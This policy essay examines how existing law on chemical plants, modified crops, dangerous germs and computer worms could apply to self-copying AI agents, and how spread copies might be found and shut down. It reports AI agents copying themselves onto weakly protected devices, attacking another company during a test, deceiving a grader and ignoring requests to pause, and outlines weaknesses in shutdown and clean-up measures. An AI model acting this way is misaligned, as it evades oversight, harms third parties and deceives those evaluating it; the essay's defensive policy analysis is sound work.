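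This method also applies to AI systems, for instance when one model monitors another, but the right value of β is hard to find. Engineers can estimate it for pumps and valves from decades of failures. Nobody has a comparable record for copies of a language model, and β for two copies may be close to 1 on one task and much lower on another.

Industrial regulation also relies on such records in other ways. Under the American standard, employers must consider earlier incidents when they analyse a process, and inspect equipment more often if experience shows that they need to. A company with a large fleet of AI agents gains experience quickly. If 10,000 copies run for 30 days without a serious failure, the company has 300,000 days of experience. By the statisticians' "rule of three", it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 300,000, or one failure per 100,000 days of running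 a copy.

But the rule assumes that the copies fail independently. If a trigger would affect all of them on the same day, the company has only 30 days of experience, and it can rule out only triggers that occur on more than about one day in ten. Adding copies would not improve this. The record also applies to only one model in one harness. Claude models released nine months apart did very differently in Palisade's tests, so a safety report could be badly out of date long before its five-year review.

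Engineers already face much of this problem with ordinary software. A program doesn't wear out, and years of successful use are weak evidence against a fault that no input has yet triggered. Safety standards for software therefore concentrate on how developers write and test it. Developers of AI models can also follow rules about training and testing, but they cannot read the weights the way an engineer reads a program.

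When a model's weights are public, users have most of the operating experience with it, and they have no general duty to report it. There is no operating experience with uncontrolled replication, so the evidence comes from experiments.

| Assumption | A company runs the copies | Weights are public | Copies spread unauthorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known operator | Holds | Holds for each copy, but nobody has a list | Fails |
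| Known site | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Measurable quantity of hazard | Partly: the company can count copies, but nobody knows how many are dangerous | Fails | Fails |
| Hazard does not increase itself or resist removal | Holds at present | Partly: people make the copies, but nobody can remove them all | Fails |
| Shutdown ends the danger | Mostly, if it works in time | Only for one owner's copies | Fails if any copies survive and can spread |
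| Recall reaches the units | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Harm is roughly proportional to units | Fails | Often fails, although users' different harnesses and tasks help | Fails |
| Failure rates come from experience | Partly | Weakly, since few users report failures | Fails |

Only one of the eight assumptions fails outright when a company runs the copies itself. Ten thousand agents in one data centre may be dangerous, but an inspector would know whom to visit and what to ask for. All eight fail for unauthorised copies, mostly because those copies have no operator.

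### Acting before the weights get out

Regulators can act before copies reach other people's computers. Until a developer releases a model, the weights belong to one company that can say where they are, so most of the assumptions still hold. A law could require a safety case at that point. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats making weights public as a form of deployment, so a developer following its approach might have to argue in advance that publication was safe enough.

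OpenAI has asked for duties broadly like these. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that in September the company urged Congress to adopt requirements on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting for the most advanced systems. All of these requirements would apply to developers, whom regulators can find.

This answer is convincing for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Such a model can start spreading only if someone steals the weights or the system itself copies them out, and the company is in the best position to prevent both. Good security is probably more useful than searching for copies afterwards.

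A safety case is less convincing when a model's weights are public. Feakins and colleagues define a safety case as applying to a given context, but people can use public weights in any context. The developer would have to allow for harnesses that nobody has written yet and for users who retrain the model to stop refusing. It could avoid this problem by showing that the model is too weak to do serious harm whatever people do with it, but even a model as small as Qwen3.6-27B can already copy itself onto weakly protected machines. Developers in countries that don't require safety cases would not have to make one, and people everywhere could download the models they release.

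### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for familiar methods in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people remain in control of AI. They argue that developers and the organisations that use AI should be mainly responsible for preventing accidents, and that regulation should fill the gaps that market forces leave. Many of the safeguards they suggest come from existing engineering. A circuit breaker stops a system that crosses a safety limit, and a fail-safe puts it into a safe state when it malfunctions. The principle of "least privilege" limits a program's access to what its task requires.

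The essay briefly considers an agent that escapes and copies itself. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a case of misalignment, in which a system acts against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that more research could settle the matter. They think the main defence lies outside the model, in better-protected computers and infrastructure, which also keep out human attackers. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm from shocks, including the theft or release of a powerful model's weights.

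Their methods fit well when a company runs the copies. OpenAI's new stop system is a circuit breaker with a fail-safe: it refuses all requests if it breaks down. Their expectations about how companies behave have been less accurate. They argue that an organisation would not give a system access to important decisions until it had performed reliably in less critical work, and that bad behaviour there would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were only taking a test, and the shutdown was far from immediate.

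Resilience has the greatest advantage where there is no operator. A password on a television box keeps out a copy no matter who started it, or whether anyone did. But somebody has to add such protections, and the makers of cheap devices have little reason to. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to make manufacturers fix security flaws in connected products, but its main duties start in December 2027 and mostly won't apply to devices sold before then.

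Resilience also takes time. In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that institutions will have to react nimbly to effects they cannot foresee, instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". This may be good advice for copies that rent their own servers and double in number every seven months, but institutions would have much more trouble reacting in time to copies that double every five days.

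The two sides disagree most about public weights. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands. They think such policies are unenforceable and make too many applications depend on the same model, so that one flaw affects them all, as when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their worry about uniformity is justified, but a very popular open-weight model creates the same problem, and its developer cannot update every copy. They cautiously support open releases for now, while accepting that these might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Open releases also make much weaker systems harder to control if those systems can copy themselves.

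Narayanan and Kapoor agree with many of their opponents that past experience is not a sound basis for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They conclude that governments should be reluctant to restrict people based on such estimates. Industrial regulators usually place the burden of proof on the company, which may not open a chlorine plant unless it can show that the plant is safe. This disagreement about the burden of proof would remain even if everyone accepted the same growth figures.

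### OpenAI borrows the safety case

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any leading-edge reinforcement learning run of its own continues. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an algorithm reinforces what succeeds. The company wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case like those in other safety-critical industries.

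IT之家 reports that several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) adds that developers would keep tamper-proof records of their agents' actions that investigators could rely on after an incident.

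By November, OpenAI had put part of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. According to Raj, every research job that runs agents must now have an approved safety case. A safety engineer from the oil industry would find most of these arrangements familiar, which is good evidence that industrial methods can work for copies that a company runs itself.

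OpenAI also approves its own safety cases. Senior staff and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may review the decisions, but no outside regulator has to accept a case before work begins, whereas a British oil platform needs that acceptance. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It says that each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. Oil companies seldom face this problem, because their platforms rarely turn out to have new abilities.

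As The Indian Express points out, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not what happens to a model afterwards. The November reviews go further, and OpenAI now monitors its leading models in most settings where employees and customers use them. It made these changes partly because the Hugging Face incident had shown that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone. All of these safeguards depend on OpenAI controlling how the model runs. They could help prevent a theft or an escape, but someone with stolen weights could run them on another computer without an approved safety case or a job number from OpenAI.

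## How does the law treat other things that reproduce?

Factory and product law is poorly suited to things that multiply, but legislators have written separate rules for genetically modified organisms, dangerous germs and computer worms.

### Bombs, bots and grey goo

Self-replication became a popular worry in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay *Why the future doesn't need us* in Wired magazine. Joy (2000) singled out robots, engineered organisms and nanobots (robots of molecular size) because they might all copy themselves. "A bomb is blown up only once - but one bot can become many," he wrote. He also expected small groups to be able to misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas building nuclear weapons had taken rare materials and closely guarded information.

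Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and knew that copying could get out of control there. He thought it could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, and he was more afraid of replicators that could do physical damage. The distinction is less clear now that hospitals and airlines depend on networked software, as the CrowdStrike failure showed.

He proposed giving up research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed him, considered the development of such technologies inevitable. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, preferred ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

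In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that might copy themselves until they had consumed the living world, a scenario people called "grey goo". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that such talk had hampered rational debate about nanotechnology and drawn attention away from more serious issues. He and Chris Phoenix had just published a paper concluding that machines that cannot copy themselves would be a simpler and more efficient way to make things from molecules. If so, manufacturers would have little reason to build machines that can.

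This argument applies only partly to AI. A company that sells the use of agents doesn't need agents that can install themselves on strangers' computers. But nobody has to build that ability separately, because an agent that is good at setting up servers for its owner has most of the skills needed to set up a copy of itself.

### Permission before release

The EU has regulated the release of genetically modified organisms since 1990, currently under *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001). The preamble's reason for a special law is that organisms released "in large or small amounts" may reproduce and cross national frontiers, with effects that may be irreversible. The directive therefore covers the release of even one modified seed, with no minimum quantity like the ten tonnes of chlorine that bring a site under industrial-safety law.

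The duties apply only to organisms that are novel as well as able to reproduce. Ordinary weeds reproduce but do not trigger them, and the directive exempts organisms made with older techniques that have a long safety record.

Anyone who wants to release the organism must assess the risks to health and the environment and send the national authority a dossier with plans for monitoring and emergencies. The authority has 90 days to reply, not counting time spent waiting for information or consulting the public. The release may go ahead only with its written consent.

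Releases must also follow a "step by step" principle. A developer might move a plant from a greenhouse to a small field and then to a larger one, reducing containment and increasing the scale each time, but only if the results of the previous step show that the next one is safe. No organism may go on the market, even for free, without satisfactory field tests in the ecosystems it could affect.

Consent to market the organism lasts at most ten years. During that time the company must monitor the organism, report the results, and act immediately on new information about risks. Member states keep registers of where people grow modified crops and can provisionally restrict an approved crop if new evidence shows that it is dangerous.

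If someone releases an organism without permission, the member state must ensure that the release ends and that remedial work starts if necessary. It must also inform the public, the European Commission and the other member states. These duties apply even if nobody knows who released the organism. Factory law has no obvious equivalent for a hazard without an operator.

### Petunias and bentgrass

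This system depends on somebody noticing. Seed World's *Unauthorised GM Garden Petunia Varieties with Orange Flowers* (2017) reports that Finnish authorities found several genetically modified orange petunias on sale in 2017, although the EU had never authorised any. The plants had come from companies in the Netherlands and Germany, which withdrew them. *GM Petunias*, a notice from New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries, mentions similar recalls in the United States and Australia.

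The British farmers' union NFU reported in *GM petunias found in UK removed from sale* that officials did not know how the modified material had entered the supply chain and had no evidence that anyone had introduced it deliberately. Growers had apparently been multiplying and selling the plants without knowing what they were. The outcome was harmless only because the petunias themselves posed no risk to people or the environment, as the Finnish authority judged in a notice republished by Right to Know, a website for freedom-of-information requests.

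In the United States, which has its own rules, a genetically modified grass was much harder to get rid of. The Scotts Company and Monsanto had developed a creeping bentgrass for golf courses that could survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Newsweek's *USDA Agrees to Not Regulate Genetically Modified Grass On the Loose* describes how windstorms in 2003 blew seeds as far as 13 miles from an Oregon test site. In 2010 the grass also crossed the Snake River from Idaho into another part of Oregon. The resistance that made the grass useful also made it hard to remove, because glyphosate is one of the most common weedkillers.

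The US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000 in 2007, according to GMWatch's *Scotts unveils eradication plan for GMO bentgrass*, a news report reposted by a group that campaigns against genetically modified crops. Years later, the company still found 424 bentgrass plants in one county and 441 in another in a single spring, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Where uncertainty grows*. The department eventually agreed to stop regulating the grass. Jerry Erstrom, a local farmer quoted in High Country News' *Genetically modified grass creeps across eastern Oregon*, said this dumped Scotts' problem on the farmers and the irrigation district.

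The European system has avoided an escape on that scale, but partly because Europeans grow so few modified crops. EuropaBio's *Building beyond the Biotech Act to unlock microbial innovation* (2026) criticizes the EU for approving no genetically modified microbial products outside healthcare. EuropaBio represents the industry, so it has an interest in looser rules, but caution about individual products would not easily explain a complete absence of approvals.

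In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted a law that relaxes the rules for some genetically modified plants. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that regulators will treat a plant as conventional if its genetic changes are limited and could also have come from ordinary breeding. Once they have verified such a plant, its offspring need no further check, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi tehnici genomice*. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The new rules apply two years after they enter into force, and they make the duties depend more on the plant's characteristics and less on how it was made.

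### Containment by level

Laboratories need to study some germs before a harmless version exists, so the law allows them to keep dangerous ones behind suitable barriers. The EU's 2000 directive on biological agents at work sorts germs into four groups. Group 1 is unlikely to make people ill. Group 4, which includes the Ebola virus, causes severe disease, may spread easily and usually has no effective treatment or vaccine. Groups 2, 3 and 4 each have a matching containment level. At level 3, for example, filters clean the air that leaves the room, and at level 4 people enter through an airlock.

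A germ's group depends partly on how well people can defend themselves against it. Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, but the virus is only in group 2, because there is a good vaccine.

The amount of the germ has no part in this classification, for a mathematical reason. If a population doubles at regular intervals, starting with a thousand times fewer delays it by

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 doublings

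If germs double every hour, a release a thousand times smaller reaches the same size about ten hours later, whereas a chlorine leak a thousand times smaller does far less harm. A very small release of germs is, however, more likely to die out by luck, as is a very small population of AI copies. The EU's 1990 directive on genetically modified microbes in laboratories did consider quantity, treating small-scale research, with about ten litres of culture or less, more lightly than larger operations. A 1998 amendment replaced this distinction with four classes of risk.

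The employer bears most of the duties. It must notify the authorities before it first works with a germ from group 2 or above. It must also immediately report any accident that may have released a germ that can cause severe illness. Public-health or veterinary authorities then take over, because they have the power to quarantine people, restrict the movement of animals and order a cull.

High containment usually works, but not always. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects cattle and other farm animals, broke out near Pirbright in southern England. The strain no longer circulated in the wild. A government-funded research institute and the vaccine company Merial were both using it at the Pirbright site, under Britain's highest containment level for animal diseases. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from an old drain into the soil, and that vehicles from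 a building site had carried it out on their wheels. The institute, Merial and the government had discussed replacing the drains for several years, but nobody had funded the work. The government department that licensed the site was also a major customer of the institute.

The virus reached eight farms. In early September, officials thought they had eradicated it and lifted restrictions, but a new case appeared within days because they had missed an infected herd. They eventually eradicated the virus after culling more than 2,000 animals. Some farmers whose animals had never been infected sued over their losses from the movement restrictions, but the High Court rejected their claims in 2009.

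### The Morris worm

Computer worms can be made without a laboratory, and legislators dealt with them through criminal law. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to show weaknesses in network security. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991), he did not want it to slow computers down, so he programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy. Administrators might have kept the worm out by faking a "yes", so he had it install another copy every seventh time it received that answer.

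Morris expected the copies to die whenever somebody shut down a computer, about every week or two. The growth model shows how small his margin was. Suppose that each copy lasts a week on average, makes *a* attempts per day, and finds nearly every computer already infected. The reproduction number is then

(a ÷ 7 copies per day) × 7 days = a

The number of copies grows once each copy makes more than one attempt a day. Copies of the Morris worm must have made many more, since machines around the country soon crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but it had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late.

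GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. That was about a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm did no permanent damage, though a few changes to the program could have made it far more harmful. University experts removed it from most sites within two days, but nobody had a legal duty to organise this work. Reynolds (1989), in *The Helminthiasis of the Internet*, credits an "old boy network" of programmers with spreading the patches by email and telephone.

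A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that he had not meant to cause any damage. The Second Circuit ruled that the prosecution had to prove only that he had intended to access the computers without authorisation. Congress had wanted to spare people whose access was "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless", but Morris had deliberately sent his program into other people's machines. (Congress has since rewritten this part of the Act, which now has separate offences for deliberate and unintended damage.)

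The trigger is therefore an intentional act, which everyone has a duty not to commit. Punishment comes after the spread, removes no copies, and requires a suspect whom a court can reach. In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world. GAO's *Information Security* describes how it emailed itself to everyone in a victim's address book. Investigators traced it to a student in the Philippines, but prosecutors there had to drop the case because the country had no law against what he had done. The Philippines passed such a law weeks later, too late to apply to him.

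### How far the comparison holds

An AI copy's need for hardware makes it easier to contain than a weed like bentgrass, which needs only soil and water. The copy must run on a graphics card, or at least on several television boxes. Defenders know which kinds of machine could host it, and there are far fewer of those machines than there are irrigation ditches and patches of damp ground where bentgrass can grow.

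Investigators can also pause a captured copy of an AI system, restart it repeatedly from the same state and observe what it does, which biologists cannot do with an organism. An exact duplicate of a weight file has the same checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. An inspector with access to the disk can therefore identify the model almost instantly, whereas the Finnish authorities needed a laboratory to identify their petunias. But compressing the file or changing a single weight produces a different checksum, and investigators cannot tell from a checksum what a model can do.

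Agents differ most from plants and germs in how quickly they can change the way they spread. Plants and germs do so over generations, through mutation and selection, while an agent can change its methods within a single task, as the University of Toronto's worm did. A risk assessment for an agent could therefore be wrong the following week, whereas one for bentgrass might still be roughly right after seven years.

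Unlike organisms, agents also act on instructions. A person in control of some copies could switch them from spreading to committing fraud with one message, or could perhaps order them to stop. Morris had no way to redirect or stop his worm, and could only ask thousands of administrators to shut it down.

These differences affect which legal tools would work for AI. Requiring permission before release suits the publication of weights particularly well, because publishing weights, like releasing an organism, is irreversible. A rule for AI would need to cover free supply, as the directive does, since developers give open-weight models away. The directive also bans imports of unapproved organisms. A similar ban would be weaker for AI, because weights can be downloaded from abroad without passing through customs, while seeds have to be carried into a country.

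Step-by-step release can also be used for AI, up to a point. A developer could open a model first to its staff, then to selected customers and then to the public, and publish the weights only after that. It could reverse any of these steps except publishing the weights. This method assumes that behaviour in a small trial predicts behaviour in a larger one. That assumption is safer for bentgrass, which grows the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, than for AI agents such as OpenAI's, which tried to deceive their grader in July.

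Containment by level is a better model for AI than thresholds based on the number of copies, which nobody knows how to set. A model's level could depend on what it can do in a good harness and on how well the likely targets can defend themselves, just as the measles virus's group depends on the vaccine. Anthropic has modelled its own AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels. A laboratory that orders Ebola knows what it has to contain before the virus arrives, but a developer learns what a model can do only during or after training, so it has to choose the barriers based on a forecast. Someone also has to pay to maintain them.

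Monitoring works while a company runs the model itself. If the weights are public, a register of the model's locations, like the one for genetically modified crops, would be incomplete from the first day. Ten-year consents would suit AI even less than the five-year reviews in industrial-safety law.

Criminal law fits a person who deliberately launches an AI worm, at least if that person lives in a country that will prosecute. It fits the Hugging Face attack much less well, because there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in, and Congress meant to exclude that kind of carelessness in 1986.

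The state's duty to end an unauthorised release would be the most valuable rule to borrow for copies that have no operator, because it would at least establish who must act. Oregon's experience with bentgrass shows that this may not be enough, even for a plant that stays in place and can be seen from the road.

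## Could copies be found and switched off once they had spread?

A law can make a government responsible for ending an unauthorised release, but the government still needs a way to do it. Futurism reports that Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, told The Guardian that a rogue AI system would soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers around the world, and that nobody could then shut it down.

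No one has yet had to remove an autonomous AI system that has spread, so ordinary malware is the best guide. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, partly supports the comparison. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he predicts that self-replicating models will become real but says they are "not going to do new stuff". He expects them to take over work that people now do for botnets, such as adapting the program to each new type of device, and so change the costs of attack and defence.

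### What a clean-up needs

Each copy in Palisade's chain had its own weights, harness and prompt, so switching off the first machine would have left the others running and able to spread. Defenders also can't count on finding every copy. For a 95% chance of removing all of 100,000 copies in a single sweep, the probability of missing any given copy could be no higher than about one in two million.

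Defenders don't need to find every copy at once, though, if they can keep removing copies faster than new ones appear. If copies left alone would double every 1.5 days, as Anthropic's estimate for household devices suggests, and defenders limit their average survival to 1.1 days, the population halves about every 1.5 days. At that rate, 100,000 copies fall to one in less than four weeks. Defenders would have to keep up this pace even when few copies are left and the emergency seems to be over.

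Somebody has to notice a copy before anyone can remove it. The owner of a television box probably won't notice one running on it, but an internet provider can see the box's traffic, and a hosting company can see what its graphics cards are doing. Defenders also have to work out what is spreading and whether a person is directing it, which security specialists call attribution. The police can look for a criminal who is directing the copies, but an arrest won't help if nobody is.

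Identifying the attacker was a central problem in *Infinite Potential*, an exercise run by RAND, an American policy research organisation. Participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack, and the need to know who was responsible shaped their discussion of international responses. RAND told them only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motives were behind the attack. Copies that double every 1.5 days would increase about 25-fold in a week.

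Defenders then need legal authority to act on the host computer. Most infected machines belong to innocent people, and breaking in to delete a program is usually a crime, even with good intentions. Since December 2016 a single American judge has been able to issue a warrant covering infected computers in many parts of the country. In April 2021 a court in Texas let the FBI delete hackers' files from hundreds of email servers without asking the owners. But Palisade's chain ran through Canada, Finland and India as well as the United States, and an American warrant gives the FBI no authority over machines in the other three countries.

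Finally, a shutdown works only if the copies cannot come straight back. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had removed malware used by Chinese state hackers from hundreds of American routers and had blocked its return. The block disappeared if the owner restarted the router, and most of these routers were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates.

### Conficker and Emotet

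Conficker, a worm for Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier for the flaw that the worm exploited, but many owners had not installed it. By January 2009 the worm was on about nine million computers, according to one widely cited estimate. Each infected computer calculated a list of 250 internet addresses every day and checked them for new instructions. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group, which calculated the same lists in advance and registered or blocked the addresses. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day, and the group began blocking those too.

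The group relied mainly on voluntary cooperation and had no legal power over the infected machines. It could count them because they contacted addresses it now controlled, but it could not make them delete the worm, because the worm accepted only instructions digitally signed by its creators.

The Conficker worm persisted after its creators abandoned it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines remained infected after six years. National centres that helped people clean their computers had made no visible difference. If nine million machines were infected at the start, the number halved only about once every two years.

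Police had more success with Emotet, at least for a while. Criminals had run this botnet since 2014 and sold other criminals access to the computers it had infected. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In late January 2021, after about two years of preparation, police in eight countries took over the hundreds of servers that controlled the botnet. Infected computers regularly fetched updates from these servers, so the police used the servers to send a replacement file. The file immediately cut the computers off from the criminals and uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

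No single law covered the operation. Each police force acted under its own country's criminal procedure, while the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated their work. The Dutch police used a power they had held only since 2019, which let them hack into suspects' computers.

The replacement file did not remove other malware that had arrived through Emotet. The people behind Emotet also started again only ten months after the takedown, in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version. By early 2022 about 130,000 computers had it. This was less than a tenth of the earlier number, so the takedown had still achieved a great deal.

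### Copies with no command server

Police could target Emotet's servers and also use them to send out the fix. They would have no such servers to use against AI copies that carry their own weights and don't need instructions. Zhou and Freeman write that such a replicator would have "no centralized point to shut off".

A botnet without a central server can still be vulnerable. In 2014 the FBI and its foreign partners broke up GameOver Zeus, a botnet of between 500,000 and a million computers that passed instructions from one infected machine to another. With court approval, they fed false entries into the lists that the machines used to find each other, redirecting them to a server under government control. This method only works on copies that communicate with each other. Since AI agents also read ordinary text, defenders could try telling them to stop, but some of the agents in the Hugging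 Face attack ignored requests to pause, even from other agents in the attack.

Some AI replicators could still be shut down from a central point. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, Anthropic also warns of replicators that use stolen accounts with commercial AI companies. Like agents that copy only their text files, these stop working if the model's provider cuts them off.

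Copies that run their own model are easier to notice than Conficker or Emotet because they transfer large amounts of data and use processors heavily. TechRadar reports that they would have to choose between spreading quickly and staying hidden. A television box may download several gigabytes in an evening of films, but it rarely needs to send that much data to a stranger's box.

Slow hardware also gives defenders time. In Anthropic's study, a smaller model took 28 to 51 hours to get a model running on a new host, and a larger one took 71 to 150 hours, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*.

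A copy split across many devices is also fragile. Each of Anthropic's fifteen television boxes held two of the model's layers, as La Nouvelle Tribune explains, and the model cannot run if any are missing. Suppose that each box lasts ten days on average before somebody cleans it, independently of the others. The average time until the first of the fifteen is lost is then

10 days ÷ 15 = 16 hours

Unless the copy had spare machines, it would stop at that point, long before it could capture fifteen more and reproduce. Clean-up that is too slow to contain a copy running on one machine could therefore work well against one spread across fifteen.

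### Quarantine and safer settings

Anthropic recommends measures that would exploit several of these weaknesses, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic warns AI could self-replicate on smart TVs, ovens within months* (2026). Defenders would watch networks for large transfers of model files, unusual communications and devices scanning for other devices. Internet providers would restrict or quarantine infected devices, and consumer devices would have stronger security by default.

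Quarantine has the best evidence behind it. The provider limits an infected customer's connection, typically to a page that explains the problem, until the customer fixes it. Quarantine cleared 92% of Mirai infections within 14 days, but La Nouvelle Tribune reports that 74% cleared up in that time even when nobody notified the customer. If removals happen at a steady rate, each figure implies an average survival time. Multiplying that time by 0.693 gives the break-even doubling time. The population shrinks only if the copies, left alone, would take longer than this to double.

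| Clean-up | Cleared in 14 days | Average survival | Break-even doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notification | 74% | 10.4 days | 7.2 days |
| Quarantine by provider | 92% | 5.5 days | 3.8 days |
| Needed against copies that double every 1.5 days | 99.8% | 2.2 days | 1.5 days |

Quarantine at this speed would not stop a small model that needs one or two days per host. It might stop the larger model, because the break-even point lies within its set-up time of about three to six days. Providers would have to act faster than they did with Mirai, which was an easy case because it stayed only in a device's working memory and restarting the device removed it. That may be why so many Mirai infections disappeared without any warning to the customer. Model weights saved on a device would remain after a restart.

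Safer default settings prevent infections, so they help even if clean-up is slow. According to Centrum.cz, some cheap television boxes leave the factory with a debugging port open, which lets others connect without proper authentication. Standard Android keeps this port closed until somebody enables it in the developer settings, and since version 4.2.2 users have also had to confirm connections. Anthropic's copying test relied on such an open port. Closing it on every new box would be cheap and would remove the easiest way in, but it wouldn't protect the boxes already in people's homes.

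Anthropic doesn't expect these defences to work completely. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes the company's advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world in which replicators are here to stay.

How much harm surviving copies could do depends on the machines they run on. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that copies on a fleet the size of the Kimwolf botnet would have the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100 graphics cards. That is a tiny fraction of one large data centre, so the copies could not do much thinking, but they could still do simpler kinds of damage. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, which ran on hijacked routers and cameras and used no AI, flooded an internet company called Dyn with traffic. Engadget reports that Amazon, PayPal and Twitter went offline for many users as a result.

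### Nuclear pulses, internet shutdowns and digital vermin

Governments might consider drastic methods if a far more capable system had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, assesses three that the United States could conceivably use worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' help. Vermeer assumed a system that threatened the survival of the government or of large numbers of people, a far greater threat than anything in the copying experiments.

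The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from each explosion creates high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the United States without Alaska and Hawaii would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The computers might still survive, because a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer thinks large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded. The pulses could also do enormous damage to power grids, on which people depend at least as much as AI systems do. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

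Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it would be hard to do. One method is for the largest network companies to withdraw the routes that direct data to its destination, but many of those companies are outside the United States. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers store copies of the information, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI system might not need names at all. A third method is to physically disconnect the cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and the main groups of cables would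 probably disrupt most traffic but not stop it completely.

A successful shutdown would seriously disrupt banking, public safety, traffic control and industrial plants. It would contain the AI system but not remove it, since every copy would still be on its host. Vermeer points out that people would have to organise the removal without the internet. They would also have trouble distributing patches and removal tools, which are normally delivered online.

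The remaining option is to send out other AI programs. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system's copies and delete them. A hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have only stolen machines. But Vermeer suspects that a program with enough freedom to win may be impossible to control. He treats a kill switch for digital vermin as optional, because the rogue system might find it and use it. Vermin without one would also be very hard to get rid of.

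In August 2003 somebody released a primitive program for hunting down copies of another program. It was Nachi, a worm that deleted the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch against it. Nachi was built to help, but it searched for new machines so aggressively that it clogged networks, including those of Air Canada and the US Navy, and it had to be cleaned up too.

Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, although he thinks AI tools are more promising than the other two. He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis and put great weight on preventing one. His pessimism applies to sudden action by one country against a system that has already spread worldwide. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, which he thinks are probably critical to any strategy. These would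 be most useful in the first hours or days, while the copies are few and defenders know where they are.

### Published weights

For open-weight models, that early stage ends when the developer publishes the weights. Nobody can recall them, because the files work without an internet connection and send no data back to the developer. The developer can close its download page or change the licence, but people who already have the files can keep, alter and share them.

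In 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone had posted the files on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but the models remained available.

In July 2026 Dario Amodei cited warnings that publishing the weights of models with strong hacking abilities creates a permanent risk, according to Freedom Bunker. He also wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject because it competes with the companies that publish these models, but the warnings are right that the risk is permanent.

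Supporters of open release can reply that old weights become less dangerous over time, because computer owners fix the flaws that a model can exploit and defenders get newer models to help find the rest. Attackers also get better models. Someone building an AI worm today would have little reason to choose LLaMA, whose largest version has 65 billion parameters, when Qwen3.6-27B is less than half the size and far better at working as an agent.

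However, attackers would reject LLaMA mainly because they can download something better. They get newer open-weight models at the same time as defenders do, so the decline of one old model doesn't mean that published weights as a whole are becoming less dangerous. An old model can also become more useful without any change to its weights, as Qwen3.5-9B did in Anthropic's tests when it could read notes left by earlier copies.

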